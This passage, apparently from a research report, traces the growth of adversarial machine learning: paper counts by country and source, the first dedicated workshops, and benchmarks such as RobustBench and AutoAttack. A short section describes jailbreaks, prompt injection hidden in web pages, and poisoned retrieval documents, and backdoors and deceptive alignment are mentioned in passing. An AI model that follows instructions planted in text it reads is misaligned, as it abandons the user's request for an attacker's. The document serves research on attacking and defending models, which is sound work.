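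For later years, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes estimates that allow a rough calculation, covering English-language articles from arXiv and many other sources. ETO's *adversarial machine learning* page lists 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organization. These are 27% of the world total, which implies about 33,000 articles altogether. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all English-language AI research over the same period, which implies a total of about two million. Adversarial machine learning was therefore about 1.7% of AI research. It was larger than research on autonomy, such as self-driving vehicles (roughly 23,000 articles), and about a quarter the size of research on large language models (more than 130,000).

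The share was probably falling by 2024. ETO gives growth from 2019 to 2024 by country, and the differences are large:

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% |
| Germany | 905 | −13% |

The ten countries that produced the most articles on adversarial machine learning together published roughly two-thirds more in 2024 than in 2019, assuming each country's output changed by the same amount every year. This is only an estimate, partly because an article with authors in two countries counts once for each. Over the same period, research on autonomy grew by 165%, AI in medicine by 213%, and work on large language models by 886%. Unless the rest of AI research grew far more slowly than those three topics, adversarial machine learning's share of the field shrank.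 An increase of two-thirds in five years implies a doubling time of almost seven years, close to the six years from the combined arXiv counts.

On the same estimate, China and India account for most of the increase since 2019. In Adversa AI's data for the 2010s, the United States led with 47% of papers, followed by China with 13.5%. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, 27% of articles had an author in China and 18% had one in the United States. The two sources define the subject differently, and neither captures much research written in Chinese, but those differences can't easily explain such a large change. American output seems to have peaked or levelled off while the world total was still rising.

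### What the counts leave out

A list of arXiv papers omits work published only in journals or conference proceedings. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveyed more than 80 papers, of which over 65% were on arXiv. If the same proportion held for adversarial examples, Carlini's 13,697 entries would correspond to about 21,000 papers. This estimate is rough because researchers in the related field of poisoning have their own publishing habits, and survey writers tend to find papers on arXiv more easily than elsewhere.

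Publication trends outside arXiv may also differ. *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning* (Paracha and Arshad, 2024) analysed research from 2000 to 2023 in Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications. It reports a 40% increase in publications on adversarial machine learning around 2021 and 2022, with more than 90% of them in journals. The 40% is hard to interpret because the periods compared in the abstract overlap. The journal share is more useful because it shows how much of this literature comes from researchers who do not rely mainly on preprints and machine-learning conferences. The review of attacks on tabular data found its 53 papers spread over 46 venues, so anyone who followed only a few conferences could easily miss them.

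Counts based on well-known conferences are much smaller. Akhtar and colleagues identified just over 400 papers in three years at the six leading venues for computer vision and machine learning. Their yearly bar chart counts only papers with "adversarial", "attack" or "defense" in the title and content directly about the problem. This is a reasonable way to avoid unrelated papers, but it would exclude even Szegedy and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

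Papers can also be counted from the citations in surveys. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers that surveys of AI security cite, by year of publication from 2010 to 2025. Both kinds are rare until about 2015. Attack papers begin to outnumber defence papers in 2016, and the gap is largest in 2021. It then appears to narrow, but the paper warns against reading much into this, because surveys take years to write and publish and therefore cite few recent papers. For the same reason, any count from surveys will seem to show a recent slowdown, whether or not one happened. The arXiv lists don't have this problem, so their evidence of slower growth is more convincing.

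The split between attack and defence papers also varies between counts and venues. Adversa AI classified 49.0% of its papers as attacks and 47.2% as defences. Akhtar and colleagues found that about 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at computer-vision venues. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defences, started from its own crawl of arXiv. A simple classifier picked out papers on adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o then narrowed them to 1,652 that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. That is about 12% of Carlini's final total, far below the share of defences in the other counts, so the filter must have been much stricter than the other definitions. The researchers checked the remaining papers by hand for public, working code and kept 40 defences.

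### What they wrongly include

Lists can also contain papers that do not belong. Lorenz (2024), who modelled his list on Carlini's and used the same rule for inclusion, wrote that he could not guarantee he had found every paper and warned that a few entries might not strictly fit the rule. ETO's *Documentation* similarly describes research topics as having fuzzy boundaries, and ETO's much larger totals as estimates that depend on judgement and statistical models.

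Waseda's classifier reached an AUC of 0.998 on papers that the group had kept out of training. This means that it gives a randomly chosen paper that belongs on the list a higher score than a randomly chosen paper that does not 99.8% of the time. It could still make a noticeable number of mistakes, because the great majority of new papers are unrelated. For example, if it wrongly accepted 0.2% of 20,000 unrelated papers in a month, it would add 40 papers to a total of 226.

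Some mistakes are visible in the titles for August 2026, where two papers don't seem to involve fooling a model. One, with a score of 73%, is about using machine learning to detect a common kind of attack on websites. The other, with a score of 40%, is about a problem in game theory.

Other entries are about attacks on learning systems but not about adversarial examples. Several papers with scores above 95% concern backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave whenever they appear. An attacker usually plants one by tampering with the training data or the model itself. These scores suggest that Carlini's own list already had many such papers, although backdoor papers share much of their vocabulary with papers on adversarial examples. If his list was broader in practice than his rule, it was closer in scope to Adversa AI's, which makes it safer to combine the two in one table.

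### Attacks on language models

The arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, has been the most important change in what the lists count. People attack these models in several ways. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page, so that it follows them instead of the user's request. An attacker can also plant false or malicious documents in a collection that the model searches before it answers.

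These attacks resemble adversarial examples in that someone deliberately chooses an input to make a model go wrong, but otherwise they fit the standard definition badly. A request to a chatbot usually has no single correct answer, and a jailbreak in ordinary prose may not be an alteration of anything. An attacker who plants a web page can make it as long as they like, so no perturbation budget applies. Some jailbreaks are close to the older idea, such as those in which an algorithm searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful question, but most measures of robust accuracy have no direct equivalent for these attacks.

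Judging by their titles, at least 50 of the 226 papers on the Waseda list from August 2026 are about language models or software agents built on them, and at least 16 have "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" in the title. The classifier gave one July paper on jailbreaks a score of 92%, but it gave two August papers on prompt injection 41%, just above the 40% threshold. Because the classifier learned from Carlini's entries, papers on newer kinds of attack may use words it does not associate with the subject, and some have probably scored just below 40%. A small change in the threshold would therefore change the count of language-model papers more than the count of papers on image classifiers.

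Without those 50 papers, the August total would be 176, or about 2,100 a year. That is slightly below the 2021 to 2025 average of about 2,200, which includes some work on language models. The number of papers on the original subject may therefore have stopped growing some time ago, and papers on attacks on language models may account for most or all of the increase since then. One month is weak evidence, though, and the two subjects overlap because many papers on images now test models that handle both images and text.

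The number of publications on automated red teaming, a newer subject, grew much faster, at least until recently. Automated red teaming means using software to search for inputs that make an AI system fail. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts 376 publications in 2022, 569 in 2023, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025. The review describes this as a sustained rise, although the count fell by about a third in the final year. That drop may be real or may reflect when the researchers ran their searches. Their search terms included "evasion attacks" and "poisoning attacks" as well as "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", so some papers must appear both in this count and in the lists of adversarial example papers. Adding the two would count those papers twice.

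## Dedicated workshops

A workshop is a small meeting, usually a day long, that runs alongside a large conference. The *Call for Workshops* for the 2014 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set deadlines of 17 January for proposals and 31 January for decisions, and scheduled the workshops for 25 and 26 June. Since five months is enough to set one up, paperwork cannot explain a wait of several years for a field's first workshop. Either too few people wanted one, or the conferences rejected the proposals.

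A dedicated workshop is one whose call for papers gives attacks on learning systems, or the robustness of those systems, as its subject. It can be a single event or a yearly series. Several similar events don't qualify:

- A tutorial teaches existing work and takes no new papers. At the 2018 conference of the AI association AAAI, for example, the presenters of AAAI's *Adversarial machine learning tutorial* (2018) surveyed what they called an "emerging literature".
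- A competition ranks entries by score, although organizers may attach one to a workshop. CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning*, held in 2021 at a leading computer-vision conference, came with a contest that had one track for attacking defended models and another for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet pictures.
- A session is a block of talks within a broader meeting.
- Many workshops accept papers on attacks without being about them. The papers in CVF's *The Bright and Dark Sides of Computer Vision* (2019) include one on patches that stop surveillance cameras from detecting people, next to work on doctored photographs and encrypted training data. For a workshop on uncertainty, the organizers' *Call for papers* had "adversarial attack defense" at the very end of its list of topics.

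### Doubtful cases from 2014 to 2017

On 25 June 2014, six months after Szegedy and colleagues released their paper, ICML hosted a workshop in Beijing called Learning, Security and Privacy (ICML, *Workshops*). The call for papers lists twelve subjects, two of which concern attacks on learners: robust learning in adversarial environments and the security analysis of learning algorithms (ICML, 2014). Most of the others are about privacy, cryptography or the use of learning to detect intruders and spam. The workshop brought the older security network together again. Three of the five organizers, Laskov, Lowd and Rubinstein, had been at Dagstuhl in 2012, and Biggio and Nelson sat on the programme committee.

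AISec, the workshop that security researchers had run since 2008, is harder to classify because its content changed while its name stayed the same. In the call for the seventh edition, held on 7 November 2014, ACM (2014) already described adversaries who try to mislead learning methods as part of a new frontier for security research. Biggio gave the keynote, according to dblp's *Proceedings of the 2014 Workshop on Artificial Intelligent and Security Workshop* (2014). Four years later the keynote speaker was Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain, who had come to the subject through deep networks. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) explored the possible threat models for learning systems, using principles that Saltzer and Schroeder had set out for secure computers in general. No single edition marks AISec's shift to attacks on learning systems, and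 its call still covers using AI to detect spam and malware.

The NIPS workshop Adversarial Training, held on 9 December 2016, has the most misleading name. The organizers, David Lopez-Paz, Léon Bottou and Alec Radford, used the term for any method in which several models learn by competing, not for training a model on adversarial examples. Their main example was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes fake images while another tries to tell them from real ones. Their abstract (NeurIPS, *Adversarial Training*) mentions "fooling or attacking" learning machines only in a parenthesis. *Welcome* (Lopez-Paz, Radford and Bottou, 2016) called the event the first NIPS workshop on adversarial training. That was true in their sense of the term, but anyone who searches old programmes for the word "adversarial" will date the first workshop on adversarial robustness a year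 too early.

Another workshop, held at NIPS on the same day, is harder to classify. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP: NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, asked how to build systems that perform well on "novel, even adversarial, inputs", and how to deploy autonomous systems safely once people can no longer easily monitor them. The workshop counts as a robustness workshop if robustness includes coping with strange inputs that nobody designed. If robustness means resisting an attacker, the workshop covered it only as the extreme case of a wider subject.

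The Machine Deception workshop, held at NIPS on 8 December 2017, was clearly not dedicated to adversarial robustness. In NeurIPS's *Machine Deception*, the organizers sorted deception by who deceives whom. They put adversarial examples, such as stickers on a stop sign, under humans deceiving machines, alongside "troll farms" that manipulate content rankings. The other headings cover bots and faked audio and video. Quartz's *AI researchers are trying to combat how AI can be used* lists "fooling the machine" as one of the workshop's four main topics. The workshop accepted papers on adversarial examples, including *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, 2017).

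### The first dedicated workshop

Two meetings in late 2017 have much better claims. On 14 September the US Army Research Office supported a one-day workshop on adversarial learning in Palo Alto. *Welcome* (McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues, 2017) lists invited talks in the morning, then six discussion groups on topics suggested by attendees, then two more talks. The groups, whose subjects included resilience, privacy, fairness and attacks on training, did not allow presentations. Ian Goodfellow spoke first, and the opening slide of *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017) is titled "An overview of a field". He contrasted ordinary machine learning, which searches for a minimum, with adversarial machine learning, which is a game and searches for an equilibrium. The workshop was clearly on the right subject, but it had no contributed papers, so only people the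 organizers already knew about could present.

The workshop on machine learning and computer security at NIPS on 8 December 2017 had an open call. Liu and Steinhardt's *Call for Papers* (2017) lists nine topics, and only the first is about using machine learning for security. The others include poisoning, adversarial examples, model stealing, the theory of adversarially robust learning and formal threat models. The organizers were Jacob Steinhardt, Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Percy Liang and Dawn Song.

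The date of the first dedicated workshop depends on how strictly one reads the definition:

| Reading | Meeting | Date | Lag from December 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older workshop that later took up the subject | AISec | 27 October 2008 | 5 years before the start |
| Attacks on learners are among the topics | Learning, Security and Privacy (ICML) | 25 June 2014 | 6 months |
| Robustness to any unusual input | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (NIPS) | 9 December 2016 | 3 years |
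| Attacks are the subject, by invitation | Army Research Office workshop | 14 September 2017 | 3 years 9 months |
| Attacks are the main subject, with an open call | Machine Learning and Computer Security (NIPS) | 8 December 2017 | 4 years |
| As above, and the use of learning for security is not a listed topic | Security in Machine Learning (NeurIPS) | 7 December 2018 | 5 years |

December 2017 is the best date for the first dedicated workshop because an open call lets people the organizers don't know take part. A similar workshop may have met earlier at a smaller conference, so the lag is at most four years by this definition. Stricter and looser definitions give dates within 15 months of one another, as long as attacks are the workshop's main subject. The lag is much shorter than three years only if workshops that covered attacks as a side topic are counted.

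By Adversa AI's count, the literature on adversarial robustness almost quadrupled in the year the first dedicated workshop was held. By the same count, there were already enough papers to fill a workshop about a year earlier.

### Workshops from 2018 to 2021

| Date | Workshop | Host | Organizers, size and editions, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2018 | Deep Learning and Security | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Vasiloglou, Perdisci, Gardner; eight yearly editions to 2025 |
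| 7 December 2018 | Security in Machine Learning | NeurIPS | Papernot, Tramèr, Chaudhuri, Fredrikson, Steinhardt; 30 papers |
| June 2019 | Security in Machine Learning and its Applications (SiMLA) | ACNS, a conference on cryptography and network security | eighth edition in June 2026 |
| 14 June 2019 | Security and Privacy of Machine Learning | ICML | |
| 16 June 2019 | Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems | CVPR | |
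| 23 August 2020 | Adversarial Robustness in the Real World | ECCV, a computer-vision conference | |
| 2021 | Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning | CVPR | ran with a two-track competition |

Workshops in the field have included one on adversarial machine learning at ICML in 2021 and the AdvML-Frontiers series, which began in 2022.

The organizers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* asked how deep learning could help with tasks such as finding malware, and only one of their seven research questions mentioned adversarial environments. The emphasis had shifted a year later, when the programme of the *2nd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* opened with a keynote by Nicholas Carlini on measuring progress in adversarial machine learning, followed by a session on the security of deep learning itself.

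The NeurIPS workshop of December 2018 is the best documented. NeurIPS (2018) lists 27 new papers and three that had already appeared elsewhere. Judging by their titles, all but about four concern attacks on learning systems or defences against them. The exceptions include a malware dataset and a method for guessing passwords. The organizers suggested that authors send work on privacy to a separate privacy workshop.

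In June 2019 three workshops met within about two weeks, two of them in Long Beach, California. For one of the Long Beach workshops, ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) divided attacks into "exploratory" and "causative", terms that Barreno and colleagues had introduced at Berkeley in 2006. This suggests that machine-learning researchers were by then reading at least some of the security literature. Two days later, computer-vision researchers met to discuss systems such as self-driving cars, the example given in CVPR's *Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2019). The next year, Kortylewski's call for papers for an ECCV workshop, *CFP - ECCV 2020 - Workshop on Adversarial Robustness in the Real World* (2020), compared such systems unfavourably with human vision.

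### What the workshops did for the field

Workshops let researchers present results quickly and still submit them for formal publication later. For the 2018 NeurIPS workshop, authors submitted at most four pages by 26 October, received decisions on 12 November and presented on 7 December, six weeks after the deadline. The workshop had no proceedings, so a paper there did not count as a formal publication. ICML's 2019 workshop also had a four-page limit and no official proceedings, and it allowed submissions under review elsewhere.

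Workshops at machine-learning conferences tended to be informal, while those at security conferences, including AISec and SiMLA, printed proceedings. Rohan Taori and three colleagues at Berkeley presented "Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems" at both kinds, first at NeurIPS in December 2018 and then in 2019 at the second Deep Learning and Security workshop, whose series prints its full papers in IEEE's proceedings.

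Quick publication also helped researchers check one another's claims. Two of the 27 new papers at NeurIPS in 2018, one from MIT and the other from two German universities, examined logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar raw outputs for two related pictures, such as a clean one and its adversarial version. The German paper's title states that these methods can fool gradient-based attacks, meaning that the attacks fail although the model is still vulnerable. A four-page paper is convenient for reporting such a finding while other people are still building on the defence.

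The workshops also widened the pool of reviewers. The 2017 NIPS workshop had a programme committee of 13, seven of them at Berkeley. The 2018 committee had 34 members, none from Berkeley. Seven came from Google Brain or DeepMind, and most of the rest were at universities in North America and Europe. In Mullins's terms, the first committee looks like a cluster and the second more like a specialty. The change somewhat exaggerates the spread, because organizers recruit people they know, and Chang Liu, a 2017 co-chair, was at Berkeley, while Papernot, the 2018 chair, was at Google Brain.

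A small number of people connected the meetings:

| Person | ICML, June 2014 | Army Research Office, September 2017 | NIPS, December 2017 | IEEE Security and Privacy, May 2018 | NeurIPS, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battista Biggio | committee | – | – | committee | committee |
| Kamalika Chaudhuri | committee | organizer | speaker | – | organizer |
| Nicolas Papernot | – | speaker | organizer | committee | chair |
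| Dawn Song | – | organizer | organizer | steering committee | – |
| Jacob Steinhardt | – | speaker | organizer | – | organizer |
| Florian Tramèr | – | – | committee | – | co-chair |

Four of the five organizers of the 2018 NeurIPS workshop had taken part in at least one of the two dedicated meetings in 2017. Biggio and Chaudhuri had also been on the 2014 committee, so by 2018 the deep-network researchers and the older security network knew each other. Only a year earlier, Biggio and Roli had complained that newcomers did not know the older work.

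These overlaps don't prove that workshops created the network, since people who already wrote papers together may also have organized meetings together. The workshops' effect on the quality of reviewing is also doubtful. Although the pool of reviewers had grown, Carlini complained in his 2024 keynote at the Deep Learning Security and Privacy workshop, as the series was by then called, that leading conferences still accepted "obviously incorrect" defences against adversarial examples (abstract in the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *7th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop*, 2024).

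### The workshops by 2026

The surviving workshop series have moved towards language models. The call for papers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *8th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2025) lists jailbreaks and prompt injection on their own line, above the line with poisoning and adversarial examples. The programme for 15 May 2025 had ten talks and six extended abstracts. In one abstract, Carlini, Tramèr and two colleagues argued that problems in adversarial machine learning are getting harder to solve and to evaluate.

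That may have been the last edition. IEEE (2026) lists seven workshops at the May 2026 symposium, including one on secure agents for generative AI, but the deep-learning series is not among them. Organizers sometimes skip a year or move a workshop to another conference, so the series may return.

AISec has grown since 2008, when it had nine papers and just one was directly about attacks on learning systems. ACM (2025) lists 24 papers for the 18th edition, held in Taipei on 17 October 2025. Five have "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" in the title, and only one is clearly a traditional evasion attack, on speech recognition for maritime radio. ACM (2026) lists 39 papers for the 19th edition, due in The Hague on 15 November 2026, with 24 on the security and privacy of AI and 15 on the use of AI for security. "Adversarial ML" is still the first topic in the call for papers, but the organizers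 have added a section on AI safety that includes deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' goals) and guardrails for autonomous agents.

Two smaller series also continue. SiMLA held its first workshop in 2019, when its organizers wrote in ACNS's *Security in Machine Learning and its Applications* (2019) that the security implications of machine learning were still unclear. In ACNS's *8th International Workshop on Security in Machine Learning and its Applications* (2026), they still describe them as insufficiently understood. The Dependable and Secure Machine Learning series, which reached its ninth edition in 2026, covers accidental faults and changes in the data as well as attacks. In DSN's *The 9th Workshop on Dependable and Secure Machine Learning* (2026), its organizers cite foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as a reason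 the subject is growing in importance.

Some of the researchers have made the same move. The programme for a June 2026 meeting, on the website of Stanford's security laboratory, lists talks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and the failures of AI agents, and a keynote by Carlini, who reviewed papers for the first dedicated workshop and now works at the AI company Anthropic (Stanford, 2026). The same website holds the slides from the 2017 Army Research Office workshop.

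## Shared tests of robustness, from attack libraries to RobustBench

Carlini's complaint that leading conferences still accept incorrect defences is about measurement. Researchers who propose a defence normally attack their own model and report the robust accuracy that remains. If the attacks are weak, this number can be far too high, with no outward sign of the error. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers produced four kinds of shared tool that help with this problem: code libraries, contests, written guidelines and a standing benchmark.

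### Four kinds of shared tool

An attack library is a collection of ready-made attacks that anyone can run on their own model. CleverHans came out in 2016 and Foolbox in 2017. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists five more, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which the US defence programme GARD later supported. Research groups that use a library don't have to write attacks from scratch, but they still choose the attack, settings and model, so two papers that used the same library can report results that aren't comparable.

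Some shared tests were contests, in which the organizers set the task and the scoring. In 2017 Mądry's group at MIT published two adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and challenged other researchers to lower the networks' accuracy within a fixed perturbation budget. These challenges ranked attacks, while the NIPS 2017 competition took both attacks and defences and ran them against each other. The conference hosted another contest in 2018. Croce and colleagues point out that because the conference contests had deadlines, they could identify only the best defences at the time.

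The MIT networks stayed in use for years because researchers routinely tested new attacks on them and on a similar pair by Zhang and colleagues. Croce and colleagues thought two networks per dataset were too few, and that some attacks might already be overfitted to them, exploiting quirks of those particular networks.

Guidelines tell researchers how to run a test but do not produce a score. According to Carlini's *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), he and many collaborators wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* in January 2019, partly from advice he had posted online in 2018. The guidelines range from general philosophy to detailed settings and include several reasons for testing a defence. One is that somebody may actually attack the system. Another is that a model can beat people on ordinary pictures but do no better than random guessing on perturbed ones, so robustness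 measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses.

A standing benchmark fixes the data, the budget and the attack, and keeps a public ranking open with no closing date. RobustBench, which researchers from Tübingen, Lausanne and Princeton released in October 2020, is the clearest example in this field. Two earlier projects came close:

- RobustML, a website, collected claims about defences along with other people's attempts to refute them. It ran no attack of its own, and people did not submit attempts often enough to keep it up to date.
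- DEEPSEC, by Ling and colleagues, tested many combinations of attacks and defences. Carlini objected that it reported average results over several attacks when it should have reported the worst case, that it tested defences under threat models they had not been trained for, and that some of its perturbations were far too large.

| Kind | Example | Released | Lag from December 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
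| Library | CleverHans | 2016 | about 3 years |
| Library | Foolbox | 2017 | 3 to 4 years |
| Contest | MIT challenges, NIPS 2017 competition | 2017 | 3 to 4 years |
| Guidelines | *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* | February 2019 | 5 years 2 months |
| Standing benchmark | RobustBench | October 2020 | 6 years 10 months |

This marker requires a way for independent groups to compare their defences. A library alone does not provide one, and the NIPS competition did so for only a few months. The best date for this marker is therefore October 2020, almost three years after the first dedicated workshop. If a one-off competition counts, the date is 2017, the same year as the workshop.

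### Why published scores were unreliable

Most attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss, and a defence can make them fail without making the model more robust, by making that gradient flat, jagged or random. Adversarial examples still exist within the allowed perturbation size, but the attack no longer finds them. Biggio's group had already encountered this effect in 2013.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine depended on unhelpful slopes, which the researchers called obfuscated gradients. When they adapted their attacks to each of the seven, keeping to the threat model in the original paper, six defences failed completely and one failed partly. Carlini later wrote that slightly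 modified versions of standard attacks had found adversarial examples that the standard attacks missed.

The guidelines came out in early 2019. A year later, Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry checked whether testing had improved. Carlini had expected to find that it "undeniably" had, but in two months they broke all thirteen defences they examined, which had been published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

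Carlini did find some improvement. Ten of these thirteen papers included an attack designed for the defence in question, whereas earlier papers had often shown only that existing attacks failed. But the new attacks were still too weak, usually because the defence interfered with the search for adversarial examples, a problem already known from 2018. Carlini was most worried that the papers discussed this mistake and argued at length that they had avoided it, when in his view none of them had.

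The failure of all thirteen defences doesn't give a failure rate for the whole literature, because the team chose defences that looked interesting and would make good teaching examples. But RobustBench's leaderboard, which wasn't compiled to show that defences fail, has similar cases. Under the benchmark's attacks, one defence from the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision is 0.28% accurate on CIFAR-10 and one from ICLR 2020 is 0.26% accurate, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary undefended network.

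Carlini gave three reasons why weak evaluations persisted. Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially for machine-learning researchers who aren't used to thinking like an attacker. Qualified reviewers were scarce, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between fifty and a hundred defence papers, so some were bound to reach reviewers with no experience of breaking defences. Finally, researchers who have spent six months on a defence gain nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. He added that reviewers favoured defences that claimed to work under every threat model, and thought that papers with more modest claims would do more for the field.

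Adaptive attacks were the most reliable way to expose a bad defence, but they take an expert a long time and can't be standardized because they differ for every defence. Croce and colleagues therefore limited which defences they would accept, so that one fixed set of attacks would reliably test almost all of them.

### How RobustBench works

The benchmark assumes a white-box attacker. The main CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses an L∞ budget of 8/255. A second uses an L2 budget of 0.5, where L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Other leaderboards cover CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet photographs, where the L∞ budget is 4/255. RobustBench also ranks models on pictures degraded by "common corruptions" such as fog and blur. These involve no attacker, so the score is an average over types and strengths of damage.

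RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjust their own step size. One of these increases the usual training loss, and the other reduces the gap between the model's score for the right label and its scores for wrong ones. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is a black-box attack, which uses no gradients, so it can succeed against defences that only make gradients unreliable. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into adversarial examples. Users have no settings to tune, so they cannot weaken the test with poor choices.

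A defence has to satisfy three conditions before it can enter:

- Its gradients must not be zero in general. Some defences round pixel values before classifying a picture, which leaves an attack with no slope to follow.
- It must give the same answer every time it sees the same picture. If a model contains randomness, its answer may be right on one run and wrong on the next, so robust accuracy no longer means the same thing.
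- It must not solve an optimization problem of its own each time it classifies a picture, because computing gradients through such a procedure is very expensive or impossible.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits usually make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. RobustBench's documentation makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees, some of which rely on randomness. The researchers preferred a trustworthy ranking to one open to everybody, but they admitted that their conditions could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them if reliable standard tests became available for the excluded types.

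Researchers submit a model to the leaderboard, and the maintainers run AutoAttack on it themselves. Each entry lists the paper, the network's design, whether training used extra data, and accuracy on clean and attacked images. If AutoAttack flags its own result as possibly unreliable, the maintainers also try adaptive attacks. Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model can report it. The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, which appears in a separate column.

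Even the lowest figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since computing the exact value is infeasible for large networks. Some methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on a given picture. One CIFAR-10 entry has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers proved a lower bound of 32.24%, so the true value lies between the two. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. For most networks, the provable accuracy is far below the accuracy under attack, which is why RobustBench ranks by attacks.

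### A worked example

Suppose that a model classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. Attack A fools it on 30 of the 90, which leaves 60. Attack B, run separately on the same 90, fools it on 25, which leaves 65. The two attacks do not succeed on the same pictures:

| Pictures the model first classified correctly | Number |
|---|---|
| Survive both attacks | 55 |
| Survive A but not B | 5 |
| Survive B but not A | 10 |
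| Survive neither | 20 |
| Total | 90 |

The model's robust accuracy is 55%. The ten pictures it got wrong before any attack count as failures, because no attack is needed to fool the model on them. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 60%, and averaging the two would give 62.5%. Both figures are too high, because an attacker can try A and B on each picture and use whichever works. Carlini made this point when he criticised DEEPSEC for reporting average results.

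Running the attacks in sequence gives the same answer with less computation. After attack A, 60 pictures remain, so B needs to run only on those. It fools the model on five of them, leaving 55.

RobustBench's documentation, copied in the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms under the title *robustbench*, includes results from a run on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The model, from a NeurIPS 2019 paper, classified 46 correctly (92%). An ordinary PGD attack from Foolbox reduced its accuracy to 58%. The first part of AutoAttack fooled the model on 19 of the 46, leaving 27 (54%), and the second fooled it on one more, leaving 26 (52%). The same model has a leaderboard score of 59.53%. With 50 pictures, chance alone can easily move the result by seven points, so the run shows how much the choice of attack matters but gives little information about how robust the model is.

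### CIFAR-10 scores since 2017

The next table shows the best CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 by the end of each year, using the leaderboard's publication dates except for Mądry and colleagues' network. RobustBench lists that network under ICLR 2018, but the table uses 2017, the year they released it.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered pictures | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | PGD adversarial training |
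| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | extra unlabelled pictures |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | larger network, extra data |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | altered copies of training pictures |
| 2022 | no higher score | | |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic pictures, new network design |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic pictures, larger network |

The share of pictures that the best model classifies correctly under attack rose from 44% to 74% in seven years, and more than half of the gain came by the end of 2019. Because the maintainers tested old and new models with the same attacks, weaker early tests do not inflate the older scores. The 2017 network has held up particularly well. Mądry and colleagues reported a score of 45.8% for it, and three years of better attacks lowered that score by less than two points.

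All the record holders use some form of adversarial training, and the main changes over time were in the amount of data and the size of the networks. The 2024 record used 6,000 synthetic pictures for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues measured how much synthetic pictures contribute in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). They trained a vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, on different mixtures of real and synthetic pictures. With real pictures only, it kept 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic pictures for each real one, it kept 73.77%.

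Their largest model reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. The AutoAttack figure, which the researchers reported themselves, would be the best on the leaderboard, but the April 2026 copy still did not include the model.

*MeanSparse* (2024) gives good reason for caution about such figures. It describes a change to already trained models that suppresses small variations in their internal signals, and it reported record AutoAttack scores on three datasets. Attacks adapted to the change later produced lower scores. The table's CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench's leaderboard, and the others come from the package's page on PyPI, the main index of Python software.

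| Dataset | Original model | Claimed after the change | After adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

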